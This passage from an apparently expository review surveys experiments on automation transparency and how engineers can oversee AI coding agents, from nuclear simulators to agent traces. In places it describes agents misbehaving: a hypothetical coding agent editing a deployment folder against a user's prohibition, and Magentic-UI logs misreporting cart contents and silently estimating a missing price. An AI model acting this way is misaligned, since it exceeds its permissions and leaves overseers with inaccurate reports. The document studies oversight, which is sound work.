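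The experiments aren't a conclusive test, because the fixed high-transparency display did not significantly improve overall accuracy in them either. In the first experiment, the researchers mixed low- and high-transparency missions, which may have kept participants from settling into a way of reading the display. In the second, they gave each display its own block of 50 missions. In the first block, participants using the high-transparency display had no advantage over those using the low-transparency one. In the last block, participants using the high-transparency display had a higher d′ (d = 0.60) and made faster decisions.

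That comparison involved fewer than 60 people, so it needs repeating, but it suggests a practical problem for incident screens. An engineer may see one only a few times a year, under pressure, and so may never get past the stage where these students gained nothing from theirs. Regular drills would give her practice. Using the same layout for everyday supervision might also help, because she would already know the screen when an incident occurred.

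Operators also differ in how much they benefit from transparency. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) reports that transparency made people with better attention control more accurate but did not help people with weaker control. A team that tests a display only on its most capable engineers could overestimate how much it will help the others on the rota.

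### Pilots and ship navigators

Students learning an unfamiliar task might use transparency differently from professionals, and two experiments with experienced operators point in opposite directions.

In one experiment, 34 ship navigators interpreted information from a system designed to avoid collisions and groundings. They worked through 16 traffic situations with four levels of transparency, which varied how much the system showed of its decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without raising their workload, but they took longer to understand the system's decisions. Whether the added awareness is worth the delay depends on how soon the ship has to turn. Better awareness is also only moderately linked to better performance.

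The other experiment had unfavorable results for transparency. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 US Army aviators on four simultaneous tasks. Software estimated each aviator's workload and could take over one of the tasks. The researchers varied whether the display showed the automation's state and reasons, and whether the software needed the aviator's agreement before taking over.

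The transparent display greatly increased the aviators' workload (eta squared of 0.35, a large effect) and made them worse at multitasking and at monitoring the system. They also understood the situation and anticipated what came next better when the display hid the automation's state and reasons. Asking for their agreement had a larger effect on comprehension (0.58) than the display did (0.29). The worst combination was a transparent display with automation that took over without asking.

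The two experiments probably differed more because of the tasks than the professions. The navigators' job was to interpret the system, so more information about it directly helped them do that. The aviators had other work, and an explanation of the automation took their attention away from it.

Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the automation's reasoning by default and showing it in selected phases or on demand. That seems sensible for an engineer who supervises several agents while doing her own work. But once she has opened an incident, her main task is to understand the agent, and her situation is closer to the navigators', so a single display may not suit both situations. The results with students also make it risky to leave the switch entirely to the operator, so opening an incident could bring up the fuller display automatically.

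The finding about consent may also be useful. If an agent resumes work after a pause without asking, the engineer's understanding of the situation may be out of date before she notices. Requiring her agreement would alert her that the state is about to change. However, the Army experiment had only 24 participants, so the size of its effects is uncertain.

### Why the reviews disagree

Reviewers who combine these experiments with work on other kinds of automation also disagree. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, give a largely favourable account. They describe experiments in which participants given more transparency accepted more correct proposals and rejected more incorrect ones, and others in which operators responded faster to hazards or system faults.

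A 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens combined the numerical results of 89 experiments, according to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that the analysis found transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. It also made people more dependent on the automation, and they may have performed worse when the automation was wrong. By contrast, Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis of ten studies did not establish that transparency improves performance on average.

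The disagreement may be partly due to the number of studies in each analysis. Suppose the true average benefit is 0.4 standard deviations, and the results of individual studies vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.7. An analysis of ten studies would typically give a range of about −0.03 to 0.83 for the average. That range includes zero, so the analyst could not conclude that there is a benefit. With 89 studies, the range would be about 0.25 to 0.55, which excludes zero. Both analyses would be studying the same real benefit, so the smaller one's failure to show it would not establish that there is none.

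The reviews may also be averaging different kinds of transparency. Sargent, Walters and Wickens counted several, including the raw data behind a recommendation, ratings of the automation's confidence and instruction in how its algorithms work. A chart that replaces mental arithmetic can save an operator time, while a running commentary on what the automation is doing adds something to read. Adding a few studies of either type to a small analysis could change its average considerably.

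Reviews may also disagree about whether a display helps because they use different performance measures. A display that makes people readier to agree with a mostly reliable aid may improve overall accuracy but make them worse at rejecting wrong advice. The Western Australian experiments found both effects.

The larger analysis makes it likely that transparency helps on average with the tasks researchers have studied, but it is much less useful for predicting what happens when an agent has gone wrong. The pooled Western Australian result is more informative about those cases because it is broken down by whether the advice was right or wrong, although it comes from one laboratory, one task and student participants.

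### Choosing between plans and diagnosing a fault

These experiments apply most directly to approval prompts, where an agent proposes a command and waits for a person to accept or reject it. This decision has the same form as choosing between Plan A and Plan B. A team that adds explanations to these prompts should therefore expect people to approve more good commands, but should test separately whether they also reject more bad ones.

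The task in the Western Australian experiments differed in kind from diagnosis during an incident. Each mission had two options, one of them correct. Participants had learned how the scores worked and practised calculating them without the aid. The true conditions stayed on the map beside the aid's figures, and participants learned after each mission whether they had been right.

The engineer has no such list of options. She has to think of possible causes, such as a lost instruction or a malicious file, before she can look for evidence of them, and that evidence may not be on her screen. Besides accepting or rejecting, she could remove a permission, restore the folder or hold the release. Some of these actions change the agent's state and could make the original cause harder to find.

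In the vehicle task, a wrong plan also has no effect until the participant accepts it, whereas the retailer's agent has already edited the files. Gegoff and colleagues make the same distinction between operators who respond to proposals and those who supervise automation that acts on its own, intervening if necessary. They suggest that supervision may need other forms of transparency, such as letting operators follow the automation's activity in real time or making mode changes easier to see.

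## Experiments with licensed crews in nuclear power simulators

Nuclear control rooms resemble incident response more than the vehicle experiments do, because much of their automation acts without operator approval and operators have to notice when something goes wrong. Researchers can study this safely in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant and its control room. IFE, a Norwegian energy research institute, has professional crews operate these simulators at HAMMLAB, its laboratory in Halden.

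*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three full-scope simulator experiments with licensed crews. In the first two, crews appeared to perform better when they could see what the automation was doing. The third did not reproduce this benefit. The automation in that experiment was the most like an AI agent because it carried out whole procedures.

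### From automatic devices to an automatic operator

The first two experiments dealt with automation that works on individual parts of a plant. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) explains the main kinds. Interlocks block actions when they would be dangerous. Controllers regulate quantities such as temperature and pressure. Limitations keep values within their operating range, and protections keep them from crossing safety limits. Automatic programs switch groups of components on or off in a fixed order.

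An operator can ignore these devices while they work properly. But if the operator doesn't know that a controller caused a pressure change, they may look for a fault that doesn't exist. They may also miss a real leak because a controller is compensating for it.

These may be the two experiments described earlier in *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Britt, Skjerve and colleagues, 2002). Licensed operators dealt with two types of automation malfunction. One interface showed the automation's activity explicitly, in graphics and words, while the other left operators to infer it. The researchers measured how effectively the operators and the automation performed together. The first experiment found no clear difference between the interfaces but suggested specific design improvements, and the second found a clear difference. If these are the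 same experiments, the later paper describes the first one more favourably than the original did.

The third experiment took place at HAMMLAB in 2009. An automatic agent brought the plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power and did basic monitoring. The crew, who had never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant, had to help when something failed. Jamieson's slides in *Visualisering og grensesnitt* (Johnsen, 2011), a collection of conference presentations, apparently describe the same agent. It had its own overview display, with circles for its status and planned activities and a panel with details of the current step. A second display divided the start-up procedure into sectors. When the agent met a problem, such as a fault in the steam supply to the turbine seals, it paused and held the plant steady until an operator solved the problem and pressed "Continue".

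The operators found that the design gave a good overview and helped them predict what would happen, and the displays increased their trust in the automation. But their overall performance was no better with the agent than without it, and they were worse at detecting problems. They also wanted more control, and the slides list as a weakness that the strategy was unclear while the agent was on hold. An engineer who pauses a coding agent could face the same difficulty if her screen shows only "paused". She also needs to know which changes are half finished and what the agent will do first if she lets it continue.

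### Why the benefit did not carry over

One possible explanation is that the agent had its own display. A crew member reading about the agent's progress isn't looking at the plant and may miss a falling water level. In the first two experiments, the information was about individual components, so designers could show it next to the relevant pump or valve. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 experiments, also found that results varied with how fully designers had integrated such information into the main task display. Only one of the 17 experiments was in the nuclear industry.

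The kind of automation could matter more than the position of the display. A controller's state is fairly simple and includes things like its target value and whether it is switched on. An agent working through a procedure has a goal, a current step and later steps that depend on the outcome of earlier ones. A display for an agent therefore has to show more, however well placed it is, and the operator has to judge whether the agent's next step suits the state of the plant.

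Skraaning and Jamieson's experiments can't separate these two explanations, because the kind of automation and the kind of display changed together:

| Automation | Information shown with the affected equipment | Separate display for the automation |
|---|---|---|
| Individual devices | Probably Experiments 1 and 2: performance improved | Not compared |
| Agent that carries out procedures | Not compared | Experiment 3: benefit not reproduced |

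An experiment that tested all four combinations of automation type and display position could separate the two explanations. If the agent's display helped when it was part of the plant picture, the separate screen would be the likely cause. If it didn't help in either position, the type of automation would be the better explanation.

A third possibility is that transparency had a real benefit that went undetected by chance, since experiments with professional crews are usually small. The 2009 experiment also varied staffing, overview displays and scenario complexity, which makes a modest effect of transparency harder to isolate. Chance is a less natural explanation for the operators' poorer detection of problems, since that was a measured difference. However, that difference was between work with and without the agent, so the agent's display may have distracted the operators, or they may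 have left the monitoring to the agent.

Jamieson and Skraaning also searched the 2009 data for episodes in which a crew had lost track of what was happening. They combined measures of awareness and performance with video, simulator logs, interviews and a process expert's live judgements. Experts then examined the 17 probable episodes, and the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. This does not necessarily contradict the detection result, because crews could have been slightly slower to notice problems on average without any of them clearly losing track.

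### What the experimenters concluded later

In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, a report for Idaho National Laboratory, the same researchers (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) take the 2009 experiment as evidence that visible automation can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. The poorer detection fits this interpretation, but the comparison doesn't establish that the display caused it.

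Skraaning and colleagues also reviewed the evidence for the three-level SAT model. Designers had put the same kind of information at different levels in different displays, so the experiments did not all test the same thing. Task performance and trust sometimes improved as designers added levels, but effects on situation awareness were weak or absent. The reviewers concluded that the evidence was not yet strong enough to guide design, and that developers had to test each display under realistic conditions. Almost all the research came from military tasks, so they thought the nuclear industry should treat it with caution.

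Hiding automation can be much worse, as it was in two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. The company assumed that the software was fail-safe and would never need the pilots' attention, so it left the software out of their manual and transition training. In both crashes, a faulty sensor activated the software, and the pilots fought a system they didn't know how to interpret. Boeing had considered a light to warn pilots if the software failed, but not one to tell them when it activated normally.

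This software was more like the devices in the first two nuclear experiments than like the start-up agent. It moved one part of the aircraft in response to one measurement, and showing that action next to the stabilizer setting would have taken little space. Skraaning and colleagues don't conclude that all automation should be visible, though. Electronic stability control in cars corrects skids silently and saves thousands of lives a year, and a driver in a skid would gain little from a description of what it is doing. Hidden automation is therefore easier to defend when it is very reliable and the person could not usefully intervene. A coding agent that has strayed from its task is not that reliable, and its operator can usefully intervene.

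### Does more automation make recovery harder?

Researchers also dispute how much an operator loses by handing over work. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of the work, for example by choosing an action as well as analysing the situation. They expected a "lumberjack effect", named after the idea that taller trees fall harder, in which more automation helps while it works but does more harm when it fails.

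Higher degrees of automation tended to go with better routine performance (a rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) but worse performance after the automation broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29). The trade-off between routine performance and performance after a breakdown was stronger in experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, as AI agents do.

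Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that these results provide little evidence about professionals. Only four of the 18 experiments tested non-students, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their speciality. With more automation, routine performance worsened in that experiment, improved in the one with airline pilots, and did not change in the other two.

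*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports in full an experiment conducted at HAMMLAB in 2002. Licensed operators worked through test procedures for a plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. In some scenarios a valve failed to close. The degree of automation had no reliable effect on response time, task performance or workload, but situation awareness rose with automation.

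The size of that rise is uncertain. Jamieson and Skraaning report a large partial eta squared (0.30) for a steady upward trend across the four conditions. The overall test for any difference between the conditions was borderline (F(3,63) = 2.68, p = 0.05), and its partial eta squared is (3 × 2.68) / (3 × 2.68 + 63), or about 0.11, which is medium by the usual convention.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply that the experiment did not test their claim. The valve failed, but the computer support kept working. Working support could well improve operators' response to a broken valve, but that improvement reveals little about what happens when the support itself omits a step or recommends a wrong one. The experiment also had no measure of routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between routine work and recovery.

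Wickens and colleagues also dispute the awareness measure, which tested whether operators knew which readings mattered most in a given situation. They point out that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The crew at Three Mile Island, for example, could have passed such a test while believing that the relief valve was shut. Jamieson and Skraaning defend the measure on the grounds that it responded to differences between scenarios and worked well in another experiment at the laboratory.

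Wickens and colleagues also note that there were only eight crews in each condition. Suppose eight crews each work under both conditions, and a higher degree of automation harms recovery by half a standard deviation of the differences between each crew's two scores. The experiment would have only about a 23% chance of finding a statistically significant effect. Failing to find significant harm in such an experiment is therefore weak evidence that the harm doesn't exist.

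In their own ratings, the operators reported more trouble staying in the loop as automation increased, which supports the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues think the ratings deserve more weight than Jamieson and Skraaning gave them. But self-ratings are a poor measure of awareness, so neither side's main evidence from this experiment is strong.

For an AI agent, the meta-analysis seems the better guide to what happens when the automation itself goes wrong, because it includes experiments that tested this. Its figures may be too high or too low for professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning have shown that there are few data on professionals, but not that professionals are unaffected.

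Their criticism also applies to most of the vehicle experiments, whose participants were students. Licensed crews know their plant, work as a team and have practised procedures for many faults. The retailer's on-call engineer is between the two groups. She may know the billing system well, but she has never seen this job and may have little practice in diagnosing agents. Results from experts working with familiar equipment could therefore make a display look safer for her than it is.

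Jamieson and Skraaning are inconsistent about whether the participants in an earlier experiment, run in France, were experts. Their summary lists them as licensed operators, but elsewhere in the same slides they say that most were engineers who worked alone. In that experiment, higher degrees of automation made routine work more efficient but had no effect on performance after a failure.

### When the indicators are false

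All these displays depend on accurate readings. *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019) describes a pilot study of what operators do when the readings are false. The researchers had in mind attacks such as Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged an Iranian nuclear facility while the control-room displays falsely showed normal operation.

Two experienced operators, one supervising and one at the controls, worked for three days in a full-scope simulator at Idaho National Laboratory. The researchers used two faults that drain cooling water from the reactor. In one, two normally closed valves opened over 20 seconds and stayed open. In the other, modelled on Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open. The operators faced each fault once with true indicators and twice with indicators that falsely showed normal conditions. Other malfunctions in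 between kept them from learning what to expect.

The core had enough cooling in every scenario, and false indicators made no significant difference to the operators' ratings of their workload or performance. But this doesn't show that false indicators are harmless, because the study had only one crew and automatic safety systems helped cool the core. The operators also did the scenarios with true indicators first, while they were still having trouble finding the right panels, which probably made those scenarios harder.

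The operators noticed that some indicators did not respond to their actions as they should have, and joked after one scenario that it could be a cyberattack. They spent the first day trying to diagnose the faults, then returned to their normal practice of following the procedures to stabilize the plant before diagnosing. Adams and colleagues suggest that a full crew might have had more time to investigate the conflicting readings.

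The engineer at the retailer could work in the same order, following a written procedure to hold the release and remove the agent's access to the deployment folder before she diagnoses anything. If files keep changing after that, either something else is writing to the folder or the removal failed, and she needs to find out which before she trusts the rest of the screen.

### Agent state beside system state

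These experiments give some support for showing an agent's actions next to the things they affect, such as its write requests beside the deployment folder's current contents. The engineer could then see a request that had no effect, or a change that doesn't match any request. If the trace and the folder were in separate windows, she would have to match them from memory.

No experiment in this group has tested that layout with an agent that carries out whole procedures, so the case for it rests on results with simpler devices and on the reasons a separate display might distract people. A single picture may also fail to cover everything an agent changes, since it can alter a folder, a database and a cloud account within a minute. The agent's plan doesn't fit naturally beside files it hasn't touched yet, so the engineer would still need a small panel showing the agent's goal, its next actions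 and the reason for any pause. That panel should leave the billing system's alarms in view, because the crews at Halden became worse at detecting problems while an agent ran the plant.

A team could compare the two layouts in a drill. Half the engineers would see the agent's activity beside the affected systems, and the other half would see the same information in a separate window. The team could time how quickly they find the agent's mistake, and also plant a second fault that the agent neither caused nor reported, such as a failing payment server. A layout that helps engineers follow the agent but makes them miss the server would have the same weakness that appeared in the 2009 experiment. The drill should also include a run in which the agent's status display is wrong, since the dispute over the lumberjack effect remains open largely because the computer support at HAMMLAB never failed.

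## Experiments on whether visible reasoning hides errors

In two other sets of experiments, people received advice that was sometimes wrong and saw varying amounts of the reasoning behind it. In one, a short reason helped people reject bad advice, but adding one more detail removed much of the benefit. In the other, people who could see exactly how a model worked were slightly worse at correcting its largest mistakes.

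### The convoy experiments

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments for the US Army Research Laboratory, each with 60 participants. Each participant supervised a convoy of three vehicles driving through a simulated city. Map icons marked possible dangers, and a commander's messages confirmed or ruled them out. An agent called RoboLeader suggested detours, which the participant accepted or rejected while also watching camera feeds for threats. Over three missions of about half an hour each, the agent made 18 suggestions, six of them wrong. Participants could have caught all six errors from the map and the messages.

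Each of three groups of 20 participants saw a different amount of reasoning. One group saw only the suggestion. Another also saw the reason for it, such as a possible roadside bomb. The last group saw both, plus how many hours ago the agent had received the report. All of this belongs to level 2 of the SAT model, which covers the agent's reasoning.

The experiments differed in how much background information participants had. In the first, the map showed dangers on the current route only, and participants learned in advance that the detour was at least as safe. In the second, the map showed dangers on both routes, and the agent's explanations were longer because they covered every icon and the weight the agent gave it.

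| Reasoning shown | Current route only: wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Current route only: right suggestions rejected (of 12) | Both routes: wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Both routes: right suggestions rejected (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 3.80 |
| Reason | 1.15 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 3.80 |
| Reason and age of the report | 2.65 | 0.65 | 1.50 | 3.10 |

The averages for rejected right suggestions follow from the total scores that Wright and colleagues report.

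When the map showed only the current route, people accepted more than half of the wrong suggestions if they saw no reasoning and about a fifth if they saw a reason. Adding the age of the report raised acceptance to 44%. Both changes were statistically significant.

Wright and colleagues think the age of the report made the advice ambiguous, and that unsure participants deferred to the agent. Participants knew what the report's age meant, but nobody had taught them how to use it. Their explanation seems more likely than overload, since workload ratings did not rise as the agent showed more reasoning. An engineer could have the same difficulty with a note that the coding agent last read the deployment settings six hours ago. She would need to know whether anyone had changed the settings since then, which the display could show directly.

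Participants' trust ratings would have been a poor guide to the best display. In the experiment with one route on the map, the group that saw only the reason made the best decisions but trusted the agent least.

When the map showed both routes, the amount of reasoning shown did not significantly affect how often people accepted wrong suggestions. Even people who saw no reasoning accepted only one of the six wrong suggestions on average. Wright and colleagues take this as strong evidence that knowing more about the surroundings can reduce complacency without any explanation from the agent.

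That conclusion is doubtful because people who saw both routes and no reasoning also rejected almost a third of the agent's good advice, compared with about 5% in the experiment that showed only the current route. Their d′, calculated from the group averages, was about 1.4, against 1.5 for people who saw only the current route. Their bias, c, was 0.2, against about −0.9. So they were much more inclined to reject advice, but no better at telling good advice from bad. This may be partly because weighing two routes made the decision harder. In the experiment with one route, the short reason raised d′ from about 1.5 to 2.3, a real improvement in judgement. A display that only makes responders more suspicious will help them catch more faulty agents, but it will also lead them to stop more healthy ones.

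### The house-price experiments

The other set of experiments dates from before language models were in common use. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 online workers across four experiments to estimate apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. This is a formula that adds a fixed amount for each feature of an apartment, such as $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot.

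Some participants saw these amounts, called weights, and others saw only the price the model predicted. The model also used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between groups had to come from how the model was presented.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including 252 who worked without a model. For each of 12 apartments, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its actual prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments each had one bedroom but an unusual number of bathrooms. One had two, and the other, which the researchers invented, had three. The model didn't account for the mismatch and added $700,000 for the invented apartment's two extra bathrooms, so its prediction was far too high.

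People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were much better at guessing its predictions, by about 0.9 standard deviations based on the reported test statistics. But they didn't follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. On the apartment with three bathrooms, they stayed slightly closer to the inflated price than people who didn't see the weights, by about 0.2 standard deviations. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, found the same pattern, with a somewhat larger difference of about 0.3 on the three-bathroom apartment.

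Someone who can predict what a model will do can therefore still miss its mistakes. An engineer might know the coding agent well enough to guess that it will edit the deployment folder next, and find nothing strange about the edit because they expected it.

### The overload account and its test

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not expect this result. In a third experiment, 1,000 people priced all the apartments themselves before they learned that a model would help them. This time, people who saw the model's weights corrected its mistakes as well as people who did not see them.

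The researchers suggested that participants may have been too busy with the weights to notice the extra bathrooms (information overload), or may have stayed close to a number they had already seen (anchoring). In the first two experiments, participants gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who saw the weights guessed that prediction well, so when the model overpriced an apartment, the number on their screen was too high. In the third experiment, participants saw their own earlier estimate instead.

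A fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed this source of anchoring by dropping the guessing step. Half the participants saw a red message about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the weights again did worse on both odd apartments, by about 0.36 standard deviations. With the message, the difference disappeared for one apartment, and for the other it fell to about 0.16 and was no longer statistically significant.

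The result shows that the harm doesn't depend on that kind of anchoring, and it fits the overload account. It isn't conclusive, because the message also asked people to consider the odd layout. That may have made them less willing to defer to the model, as well as more likely to notice the bathrooms.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest flagging unusual cases, asking people for their own estimate first, and hiding the model's workings until someone requests them. Flagging has the most direct support because they tested it with random assignment. Hiding the workings is riskier for incident screens because participants in the vehicle experiments seldom chose to see more detail. Asking for a judgement first could be worth a few seconds of an engineer's time. She could look at the list of changed files and decide whether the changes suit the job before she reads the agent's explanation.

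### Three ways reasoning could hide an error

Overload is one of at least three mechanisms that could make people accept more errors when they see more reasoning. They call for different changes to the display:

| Why the person accepts the error | Had they noticed the anomaly? | Would a reward for accuracy help? | Change that should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reasoning draws attention away from the anomaly | No | Probably not much | Flag the anomaly |
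| Having reasons seems to prove competence | Yes | Probably not much | Show evidence against the answer |
| Checking takes too much effort | No, because they didn't look | Yes | Make the check quicker |

Experimenters would learn the most by finding out what a person knew when accepting a wrong answer. They could blank the screen just afterwards and ask how many bathrooms the apartment had. Someone who remembers three bathrooms but still accepted the price had noticed the anomaly and deferred to the model. Someone who doesn't remember may have been distracted by the display or chosen not to check. A larger reward would help to separate these two causes, because it should lead people who were saving effort to start checking, but people who were distracted should still miss the anomaly.

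A team could do this in a drill by asking the engineer, after she approves the agent's work, which folders the agent changed. If she names the deployment folder and says the agent's reason for editing it sounded sensible, she needs to see the user's prohibition next to that reason. Moving the folder list to the top of the screen won't help her.

The house-price experiments support distraction as the explanation for the harm, because flagging the anomaly removed most of it. They give less support to the idea that people took the weights as proof of competence. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature model's weights were slightly more confident in the model than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions, but the second experiment did not reproduce this.

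### Making a check cheaper than the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking an explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. In their account, people weigh the effort of a check against what they expect to gain from it, so an explanation reduces over-reliance, the acceptance of wrong advice, only if checking it takes much less effort than doing the task.

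In five studies, 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit for each maze, and its error rate was usually one in five. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, that route passed through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, which people could solve fairly easily themselves, the highlighted route made no detectable difference. In large mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced over-reliance. Writing the same route out as directions ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation, because people had to trace it on the maze step by step. In the most obvious version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and participants accepted none of the wrong exits. Only 15 people saw that version, so the true rate of accepting wrong exits is probably not zero.

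Participants also relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time, a check that always finds the right exit is worth an average of ten cents at the higher rate but only a fifth of a cent at the lower one, so skipping it for that little is not careless.

This account fits the convoy results fairly well. If the agent's reason is a possible bomb, the participant can go straight to the commander's message about it. In the experiment that showed both routes on the map, the explanations were longer and covered several dangers, so checking them was probably not much easier than choosing a route unaided. Participants in that experiment took 11 to 12 seconds to decide on the wrong suggestions, compared with seven to eight in the other, and the reasoning did not clearly help them.

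This account explains only part of the house-price results. It correctly predicts that showing the weights won't help, because a list of weights doesn't make an extra bathroom easier to spot. But it doesn't explain why people did worse with the weights, unless reading them used up effort or attention that people would otherwise have spent on the apartment.

The maze was also an unusually favourable case because the walls were on the screen and a wrong route always crossed one. An agent's written reasoning can leave out the step that went wrong, and then checking the text won't reveal the error. Designers can provide an equivalent of the blue line where there is a fixed rule to compare with. For example, software can colour every edit outside the permitted folders without relying on the agent's account, but it can't check a claim that the edits were necessary in the same way.

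### What the meta-analyses add

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) was for several years the broadest evidence on people working with AI. It combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Effect sizes are in Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples. People working with AI did better than people alone (0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (−0.23). This shortfall was slightly larger for decisions between fixed options (−0.27).

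Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might pay less attention to explanations and more to which tasks people and AI are each good at. In experiments where people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (0.46). In a bird-identification task, for example, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). One possible reason is that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. An engineer who knows the billing system might therefore judge the agent's work on it well, while a colleague from another team would gain less from the same screen.

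The average mixes easy checks with hard ones, and the maze studies suggest that results differ between the two, so it doesn't show that explanations are useless. It also doesn't separate right advice from wrong, so we can't tell from it whether explanations made people accept more errors.

More recently, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. The overall pattern was the same as in earlier work, with a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Unlike in the earlier work, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people alone.

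That is only weak evidence that explanations help people catch errors. The analysis was exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways from those without. People can also do better just by agreeing more often with an AI that is usually right.

### Newer experiments with language models

The regression weights in the house-price experiments were the model's actual calculation. A language model's chain of thought may not be what produced its answer, so it can mislead readers as well as distract them. Recent experiments show how people judge answers when they see such reasoning.

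Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems that most could not solve themselves. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. There were 25 people in each group, and three of the five groups saw the following:

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
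|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The percentages of wrong answers accepted can be calculated from the other reported scores. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support that, since the full reasoning led to just as many correct judgements. It led people to accept more right answers, as transparency did in the vehicle experiments, but didn't help them reject wrong ones. The arguments for and against look more promising for helping people reject wrong answers, but each group judged only about 100 of these, so a drop from 53% to 47% could easily be chance.

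The way a display arranges the reasoning may also matter. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people reasoning in six formats, with faults deliberately inserted in some examples. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at detecting and locating faults in plain step-by-step reasoning. The preferred formats also led to more false alarms on correct reasoning. The examples averaged fewer than four steps, whereas an agent's run of 400 steps needs some structure to be readable at all. The result is therefore a reason to test a structured view with inserted faults rather than abandon it.

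Other recent work suggests that fluent reasoning can be persuasive in itself. *Critical or Compliant?* found that people who missed a flaw in a chain of thought agreed with the model more and trusted it more. But finding a flaw would also lower trust, so this doesn't show whether the trust or the missed flaw came first. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports a similar weakness in small AI models that judge other models' answers. On one set of questions, only 23% of the answers were right, but a small model judged 58% of them correct, and even more when it could read the reasoning. The paper's explanation is that reasoning can stay coherent after an early mistake. If so, an engineer who reads only the latest steps of a trace may find each one sensible and miss the earlier mistake they all depend on.

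## Studies of people reading AI agent traces

In several recent studies, people read an AI agent's trace and judged whether its result was right or tried to work out why it had failed. Most of the studies were small, and nearly all used finished runs. New trace displays often saved people time and made the work feel easier, but there is less evidence that they helped people catch more mistakes.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that can browse the web, run code and work with files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

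### The original trace and the shopping cart

Magentic-UI's main panel lists the task, the agent's plan and a description of every action. Users can collapse a group of actions into a short summary. A second panel shows the live browser and keeps screenshots. An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. The agent adds a final answer when it finishes.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a pizza in an online cart, list a recipe site's tuna appetizers in a file, and work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Participants could change the plan or take over the browser at any time, but 16 of the 31 completed attempts still ended with a wrong result.

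One participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order. According to the log, the agent had added three items, and the participant believed it without checking the cart in the browser, which held only two. The participant took a report of an action as proof of its effect, as operators did with the relief valve's light at Three Mile Island.

The error in the aquarium task was less visible. In six attempts the agent could not find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer. Many participants looked mainly at the final answer and opened the steps only if something seemed off, partly because the trace was long and repetitive. An estimated price looks like any other price, so it gave them no reason to open the steps.

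### Three ways to condense a trace

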